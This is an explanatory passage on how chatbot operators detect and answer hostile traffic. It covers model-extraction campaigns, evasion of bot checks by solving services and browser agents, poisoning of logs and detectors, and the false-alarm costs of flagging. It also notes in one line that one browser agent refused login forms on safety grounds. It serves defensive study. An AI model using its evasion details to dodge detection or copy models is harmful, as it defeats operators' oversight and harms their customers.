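An operator can mistake its own customers for attackers, just as a provider can mistake an operator's traffic for distillation. A script and a customer may send the same words, so the operator also has to judge a session by other signs, such as how fast the messages arrive and where they come from.

### What each signal reveals

| Signal | Attacks it can reveal | What it misses |
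|---|---|---|
| Rate and timing | Scripts that run up the bill, bulk copying from a few accounts | Campaigns spread over many accounts, a single evasive message |
| Account age and payment | Batches of new accounts opened for copying, spam or planted ratings | Stolen or long-established accounts, anonymous visitors |
| Network origin | Scripts running in rented data centres | Traffic relayed through home connections |
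| Similarity between sessions | Copying with template questions, repeated jailbreaks, coordinated ratings | Reworded messages, relayed questions from real people |
| Spread of topics | Freeloaders, copying that covers every subject the agent knows | Refund fraud, false claims about the operator's own products |
| Tokens per session | Very long conversations, pasted programs, puzzles for reasoning models | Short spam under per-conversation billing, most evasion and poisoning |

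Evasion is the hardest attack to find this way. Chris Bakke got his one-dollar car offer with only a few messages, similar in number and length to any shopper's. To catch such a message, the operator has to check what it asks for or, more reliably, what the agent is about to do. An attacker can also poison the agent's data without sending it any traffic, for example by posting a false telephone number on a bank's help forum.

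Looking for similarities between accounts works well against careless attempts to copy a model. The largest campaign that Anthropic has reported ran more than 151 million exchanges through over 3,500 accounts in three months, according to *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026). Anthropic could link the accounts because they all used the same fixed prompt. It also found accounts in DeepSeek's alleged campaign that shared payment methods and synchronized their requests.

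Internet addresses are a weaker signal because an attacker can rent new ones, and an office or mobile network may put hundreds of customers behind one. A program's TLS fingerprint, the way it sets up an encrypted connection, tends to stay the same when its address changes. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) cites earlier work in which fingerprint-based detectors still worked when addresses changed, but adds that most evaluations predate AI agents that operate a browser.

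### Comparing groups of messages

If an attacker spreads a campaign thinly enough, no single account looks odd. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, therefore tested whole batches of 1,500 queries against batches of past normal traffic. Their detector converts each query to numbers that represent its meaning and computes

score = average similarity within the new batch + average similarity within the old batch − 2 × average similarity between them

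Suppose two messages have a similarity of 1 if they are about the same topic and 0 otherwise. If a bank's normal traffic is half about balances and half about lost cards, a new batch with the same mix scores 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0. A batch entirely about balances scores 1 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5.

The score is proportional to the square of the attacker's share of the batch. If 5% of a batch comes from an attacker, the score is 1/400 of what it would be if the whole batch did. The detector therefore caught every batch of pure attack traffic and 93.7% of batches with a 10% attacker share, but only 59% of those with a 5% share. It raised false alarms on 0.3% of normal batches.

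Most of the normal queries in that test came from public data sets, which are tidier than real traffic. Khilar ran the same kind of test on weeks of real chatbot conversations, with a threshold meant to give false alarms in 1% of weeks, and got them in 11.6%. Real users also act in groups. A homework deadline sends many students to the same problem, and a company's staff may all paste from one template.

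Khilar's most robust detector looks for accounts whose topics deviate from normal in the same direction. In 17 weeks of data not used to design it, it caught a simulated campaign of mathematics questions every week, with false alarms in about 2% of tests. When half of the campaign's messages were ordinary chat, it still caught 50% to 96%, depending on the setting. Detectors that checked accounts individually had caught almost nothing in earlier weeks.

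The test conditions were favourable, because the 50 hostile accounts made up 14–50% of the accounts in each test. Khilar found no detector that was both sensitive and properly calibrated when that share was 2.5% or less. The method also detects coordination whether or not it is hostile. Ten accounts working through a standard mathematics test, as a company might do when choosing a model, triggered the detector every week.

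Timing can link accounts without anyone reading their messages. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (2026), also by Khilar, uses only the start and end times of each request. Suppose one program alternates between two accounts so that exactly one is always busy. Each account's activity varies, but their total doesn't. With *X*ᵢ as the number of requests account *i* has in progress, the test computes

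*R* = Var(Σ *X*ᵢ) / Σ Var(*X*ᵢ)

Here *R* is 0, while two unrelated customers would average about 1. Given a fifth of a campaign's accounts, the method could rank most of the others above unrelated accounts within 20 minutes. It worked equally well on a legitimate company that spread its work over several accounts. According to Khilar, timing shows that accounts share machinery but not why they share it.

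### Rate limits

A common rate limit gives each account an allowance of *B* messages that refills at *r* messages a minute, so no account can send more than *B* + *rt* messages in *t* minutes. With *B* = 10 and *r* = 2, a customer can type quickly for a while without noticing the limit, but a script can send at most 130 messages from one account in its first hour.

Copying the sentiment classifier from the earlier experiments took about 6,700 queries. Under this limit, that would take one account nearly 56 hours, but an attacker with 100 accounts could send 67 queries from each and finish in under half an hour. Rate limits therefore depend on accounts being hard to get. Limiting messages per internet address instead would slow everyone in an office that shares one address.

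The limit should count tokens as well as messages, because messages vary in cost. One account could still send 2,890 messages in its first day. These would cost the operator about $22 at $0.0075 each, but $509 if each were a short reasoning puzzle costing $0.176.

Rate limits also help a little against evasion by reducing the number of attempts, though neither message limits nor token limits stop an attack that works the first time. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, cutting the attempts from 100 to 20 lowers the attacker's chance of at least one success from 87% to 33%.

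### From CAPTCHAs to "Broken Gates"

Websites have long used CAPTCHAs to keep scripts out. These tests set a task, such as reading distorted letters, that was once much easier for people than for programs. Programs caught up, and the puzzles also drove customers away, so many sites now use silent checks of the browser, the device and the visitor's history. Google's reCAPTCHA v3, for example, shows no puzzle and gives each session a score from 0 to 1.

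In *Broken Gates*, Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues (2026) tested how well both kinds of check resist current automation. They assumed an attacker who wants to make money from automated logins, form submissions or bulk copying of web pages. The attacker can pay a solving service, run or modify AI agents, use a genuine browser with an established account and connect from a reputable address, but has no access to the website's server or secret keys.

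The researchers protected seven login pages of their own with four products, some in two versions. They first tried seven paid services that use software, human workers or both to pass such checks.

| Defence | Services that offered to pass it | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| hCaptcha, easy puzzles | 2 of 7 | 100% |
| hCaptcha, hard puzzles | 2 of 7 | 58% and 100% |
| reCaptcha v2 (puzzle if in doubt) | 7 of 7 | 100% |
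| Cloudflare Turnstile (browser check) | 6 of 7 | 100% |
| reCaptcha v3 (silent score) | 7 of 7 | 0–63%, average 23% |

Ousat and colleagues conclude that puzzles now offer little protection and that silent scoring moves the difficulty elsewhere. But Turnstile shows no puzzle either, and the services that supported it always passed, so the advantage of reCaptcha v3 must come at least partly from what it scores.

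Prices ranged from $0.10 to $5 per 1,000 checks. If a bank puts one check in front of each conversation, even the highest price adds only half a cent per conversation to the attacker's costs. The ten-turn conversation in the earlier example costs the operator 6.4 cents in tokens, or $2 under Salesforce's list price. A puzzle may deter someone casually looking for free use of the chatbot, but it won't make it too expensive for an attacker to run up the operator's bill.

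The researchers also tested eight AI agents that operate a browser. Results varied widely when the agents ran in their standard form. Manus failed all 20 attempts against each defence, and Comet declined to fill in the login forms on safety grounds. Only NanoBrowser, which runs inside a user's own browser, consistently passed reCaptcha v3.

Further tests showed that reCaptcha v3 depended heavily on the browser's account history. Four agents each failed all 20 attempts without an established consumer account, but passed 18 to 20 out of 20 with one. The few failures with an account occurred because the agent didn't finish the login. In a larger test with two of the agents and four language models, between 55% and 99% of attempts completed the login, and every completed attempt scored at least 0.9.

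Ousat and colleagues found no measurable extra cost per attempt once an agent had a trusted account. But they already owned the account, so they did not measure what one would cost to obtain or how heavily an attacker could use it before Google stopped trusting it. They also tested only desktop Chrome and their own login pages. Their results show that a high score is poor evidence that a visitor is human, but an operator can still limit what each account does after it gets in.

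Researchers have recommended tying trust to a particular device, for example through a cryptographic statement that the device is genuine. An attacker would then need more devices, not just more copies of a browser profile. But customers with old or unusual devices might also fail the check.

### Customers who send their own agents

Even a perfect test for humans would not reliably separate customers from attackers, because a customer may now ask an AI assistant to find out why a refund is late. The assistant would look like an attacker by most of the signals above if it contacted the shop's chatbot from a data centre, replied within a second and used the same phrasing for thousands of other people.

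An agent can name itself in the User-Agent field, a line of text sent with each web request, but any program can use the same name. Lists of approved internet addresses are little better, because many companies rent addresses from the same cloud provider. Meunier and Major (2026) propose cryptographic signatures instead in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, an unfinished September draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards.

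Under the proposal, the company behind an agent keeps a private key and publishes the matching public key at a web address. The agent signs each request and includes that address. The shop's server fetches the public key, checks the signature and can recognise later requests from the same source, even if the agent's internet address changes. A related draft, IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), describes a public card that can list an agent's purpose and how many requests to expect from it.

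A valid signature doesn't show who operates the agent, whether it is harmless or whether a customer authorised the request, as Meunier and Major state. If an assistant company has a million users, one signature may cover all of them, so a shop that blocks that signature because of one abusive user also blocks the others. The shop still has to ask the customer to sign in and approve what the agent may do for her.

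The draft's minimum requirements are also weak for a chat window. The draft allows a signature to cover only the name of the receiving website, so anyone who sees such a request can reuse its signature with a different message until the signature expires. The draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours. A chatbot's operator should insist on a signature that also covers the message, which the draft allows but does not require.

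Hostile agents can leave their requests unsigned and pose as people, and tests by Ousat and colleagues suggest they could often pass. Signatures help a shop recognize and admit honest agents, but a missing signature doesn't show whether the sender is hostile.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a bank's agent handles 1,000,000 sessions a month and 1% are hostile. A detector catches 95% of the hostile sessions and wrongly flags 2% of the others. It flags 9,500 attacks and 19,800 customers, so only 32% of its flags are right. In general, if *h* is the hostile share, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of correct flags is

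*hd* / (*hd* + (1 − *h*)*f*)

The next table varies the hostile share and the false-alarm rate but keeps detection at 95%.

| Hostile sessions | False-alarm rate | Attacks flagged | Customers flagged | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 9,500 | 19,800 | 32% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 9,500 | 990 | 91% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 950 | 19,980 | 5% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 950 | 999 | 49% |

Raising detection from 95% to 100% in the first row would increase the share of correct flags by only about one percentage point, so the false-alarm rate matters far more. Anthropic reports a false-alarm rate below 0.1% for its distillation safeguards, a figure also reported in The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. A bank shouldn't assume it can do as well, because the figure is Anthropic's own and attempts to extract hidden reasoning are probably easier to recognise than a dishonest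 refund request.

A second check can remove many of the errors. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* explains that the low-compute first check in its two-stage system can tolerate more false alarms because it refuses nothing itself. In the bank's case, the second check would examine only 29,300 sessions. If it confirmed 95% of the attacks among them and wrongly confirmed 5% of the customers, it would leave 9,025 attacks and 990 customers, and 90% of the final flags would be right. This works only if the second check uses different evidence, because two classifiers that both treat the word "fraud" as suspicious will make the same mistakes.

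### What to do with a flagged session

Blocking is only one possible response, and a mistake costs the customer less under most of the alternatives.

| Response | Effect on an attacker | Cost to a wrongly flagged customer |
|---|---|---|
| Slow the replies | Less traffic, unless he opens more sessions | A wait |
| Ask for a login | Limits on the account now apply to him | An extra step, or no help if she has forgotten her password |
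| Use a cheaper model | A smaller bill to inflict, poorer answers to copy | Possibly a worse answer |
| Exclude the session from training data | No poisoning through logs or ratings | Nothing immediately |
| Block | The session ends | No service |

Let *p* be the probability that a flagged session is hostile, *S* the amount a response saves if it is, and *C* the cost if it isn't. The response is worthwhile when *pS* exceeds (1 − *p*)*C*, or

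*p* > *C*/(*S* + *C*)

Suppose blocking a hostile session saves the 50 cents that a forty-turn conversation costs, and turning away a customer costs the bank $20 in lost business. The bank should then block only when it is 98% sure the session is hostile. If slowing the replies saves 25 cents in a hostile session and costs five cents when it annoys a customer, 17% is enough. These values are invented, but the two thresholds would remain far apart even if the values changed a lot. The first detector's 32% falls between them, so the bank should slow the sessions it flags, not block them. An attempt to steal $5,000 would justify much more friction, though checking the transfer itself would be better than judging the whole conversation.

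Excluding flagged sessions from training would remove only 2% of the bank's genuine conversations, but the detector's mistakes are unlikely to be random. If it often flags people who write in broken English, the next version of the agent will be trained on fewer of their conversations and may serve them worse.

Anthropic uses several levels of response, including usage caps and account bans, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. It has also charged for some blocked requests since 24 September, and KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* points out that an innocent customer may find this hard to accept. A bank's customers don't pay by the message, so the bank would bear the cost of its own false alarms.

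### How one defence affects another

Rate limits hinder both attacks that run up the operator's bill and attempts to copy the model, but they also encourage attackers to use more accounts, which makes each account look more normal. The limits can still make those accounts easier to link. A campaign can hide from Khilar's timing test by keeping each program on its own account, but when account limits were tight and accounts could handle few requests at once, this cut its throughput to 55–61% of what it would otherwise have been. Combining limits with timing analysis may therefore protect an operator better than either one alone.

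Khilar proposes testing a suspected group of accounts by slowing them at random times to see whether their work moves to other accounts. In simulations, this exposed every campaign that reassigned its work, but it flagged 82–98% of legitimate teams whose software switched accounts automatically. The test took 12 weeks and degraded the service for everyone in the suspected group.

A detector learns what is normal from past traffic, so spam left in the logs can distort it, just as it can distort the retraining of a model like the bank's intent classifier. When a simulated campaign grew slowly through the weeks used for calibration, the detection rate of Khilar's most robust method fell from 98% to 32%. But if every flagged session is removed from those weeks, a detector that flags customers suddenly asking about a new product will never learn that such questions are normal. Khilar recommends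 keeping an old, frozen baseline beside the current one and checking how far they drift apart.

Degraded answers protect a model but harm customers flagged by mistake. If the bank gave subtly wrong answers to all its flagged sessions, 68% of those answers would go to customers. A cheaper model also gives worse answers, but they aren't deliberately wrong. Requiring a login misleads nobody, though the operator collects more personal data.

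Detailed logs help with almost every method described here, but they are also a target for theft. A complete record of a bank's conversations contains addresses, account problems and perhaps passwords that customers typed by mistake. Khilar adds that pooling everyone's queries for detection can create new ways for private information to leak. The timing test needs only account identifiers and two timestamps per request, so an operator could keep those and the token counts for a year but delete the text after a month. If it then discovered a false memory six weeks after the conversation that created it, it could no longer reread that conversation.
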